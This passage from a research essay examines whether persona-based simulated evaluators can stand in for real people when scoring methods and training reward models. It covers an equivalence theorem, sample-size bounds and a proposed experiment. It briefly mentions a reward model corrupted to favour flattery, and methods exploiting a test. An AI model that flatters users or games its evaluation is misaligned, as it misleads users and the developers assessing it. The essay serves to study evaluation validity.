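A "method" here is any procedure that submits something, receives a score and may use that score to decide what to submit next. If both conditions hold, the probability of a whole series of submissions w and scores o is a product over rounds:

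P(w₁, o₁, …, w_T, o_T) = Πₜ π(wₜ | earlier rounds) × Q(oₜ | wₜ)

The first factor, π, describes how the method chooses its next submission, and the second, Q, describes how the evaluators score it. Using personas instead of people leaves π unchanged but changes Q_people to Q_personas.

Kang then shows that any such replacement is equivalent to a change of population. Suppose a test has two possible panel members, where member 0 scores according to Q_people and member 1 according to Q_personas. Replacing a panel of member 0 with a panel of member 1 changes only who is on the panel, and the method receives exactly what it would have received in the real swap.

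For the other direction, he gives an example of what goes wrong when a method can see individual votes. Two evaluators vote yes or no, and the official score records only whether they disagree. Each evaluator votes yes to submission 0 with probability 0.1 and to submission 1 with probability 0.4 on one panel, and with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 on the other. Both panels disagree 18% of the time about submission 0 and 48% about submission 1, so the official scores for each submission follow the same distribution on both panels. But a method that sees the votes can submit 0 first, then submit 1 if the first evaluator voted yes and otherwise submit 0 again. In the second round, it will see disagreement 21% of the time with the first panel and 45% with the second, so swapping the panels changes more than how each submission is scored.

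Personalized reward learning breaks the first condition because it needs to know who gave each label. Kang notes that releasing stable identifiers for evaluators causes the same problem as releasing votes. A pooled reward model can satisfy both conditions if each label is anonymous and comes from a newly drawn persona, who serves as a panel of one.

Even then, the theorem doesn't show that the new population is the right one. The construction with two panel members places no restrictions on Q_personas. It would work equally well if the personas always preferred the opposite of what people prefer, or if the scores were random. Kang acknowledges that the equivalence looks "almost tautological" and that human and persona scores need not match, just as a method can score differently in New York and Jakarta. The result is useful because a developer can check the two conditions and rule out certain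 ways for a method to exploit the test.

A test on personas can meet both conditions perfectly and still lead a developer to release the wrong chatbot, because personas may not share real users' preferences. Suppose 60% of real users prefer chatbot A to chatbot B, but only 35% of personas do. A developer who relies on the test will release B.

Using more personas won't make the scores a better guide to what real people prefer. Kang also calculates how many personas are needed to tell two submissions apart. If the submissions' average scores among personas differ by Δ, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order with L personas is at most exp(−LΔ² / 4σ²). For a difference of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, 300 personas bring this chance below 5%. But the correct order here is the one that the whole population of personas would give,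 so a larger panel only makes the developer more certain about what personas prefer.

Kang applies the calculation to a test in *TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025), which optimizes advertisements for simulated consumers. The method beat its rivals in all eight advertising scenarios, and it still beat them when the judge was a single language model without a persona. This is decent evidence that the method is good at scoring well with whichever evaluator is used, but it doesn't show whether real consumers would like the advertisements.

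### The missing experiment

To find out whether good scores predict a useful reward model, a developer would have to vary the scores and keep everything else the same:

1. Take a dataset of human choices, such as Community Alignment, and set aside some prompts and some people for testing.
2. Have personas from several sources label the same training pairs, and score each set of labels on repeatability, transitivity, learnable differences, agreement with individuals and coverage.
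3. Train the same kind of reward model on the same number of labels from each source. Train one more on human labels and another on labels made without personas.
4. Test every reward model on the same held-out human choices. A personalized model would first see a few choices from each test user and then predict the rest.

The developer could then check whether the sources with better scores produced more accurate reward models, and which scores predicted accuracy. The developer could also compare these models with the one trained on human labels, to measure how much accuracy was lost by using personas, and with the one trained without personas, to see whether personas helped at all.

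A handful of sources wouldn't be enough. With four sources, a meaningless score has a 1 in 24 chance of putting them in the right order. If the developer tries six unrelated scores of this kind, there is about a 23% chance that at least one gets the order right. Sources also differ in many ways at once, so a source with better coverage might do better for some other reason.

The developer could solve both problems by deliberately damaging copies of one good source, much as Sprejer and colleagues corrupted their ratings. One copy could have random label flips, another could lack every persona that likes short answers, and a third could favor flattery. Each kind of damage would lower some scores and leave others nearly unchanged, so a drop in accuracy would be easier to explain.

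Held-out choices still wouldn't reveal every flaw in a reward model. In the flattery example, the reward model would get 82% of test pairs right, because few of them involve flattery. The last step should therefore be to use each reward model to select a chatbot's responses or train the chatbot, and have people compare the resulting responses.

Several studies contain part of this experiment. *Personalized RewardBench* trains its reward models on one set of preferences derived from Chatbot Arena and tests them all on the same questions about art, lifestyle and society. This shared test is the right kind, but the paper compares ways of building a reward model, not sources of personas. In PRISM-X, personas recovered the overall ranking of the chatbots, but Kirk and colleagues used them only as judges and trained only on human preferences.

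*Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) compares user simulators and reward models on several benchmarks. It trains two of the reward models separately on each benchmark because such models "do not transfer zero-shot" (they don't work on a new dataset without further training), so it gives their results only for reference. If reward models have trouble with datasets they weren't trained on, a good result on persona labels is a particularly weak guide to how well a model will work for real people.

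FSPO and PReF both trained on persona data and then tested with real people, who preferred the personalized responses 68% and 67% of the time, respectively. These similar results don't show whose personas were better, because the studies also differed in their training methods, baselines, questions and participants, and each used only one kind of persona data.
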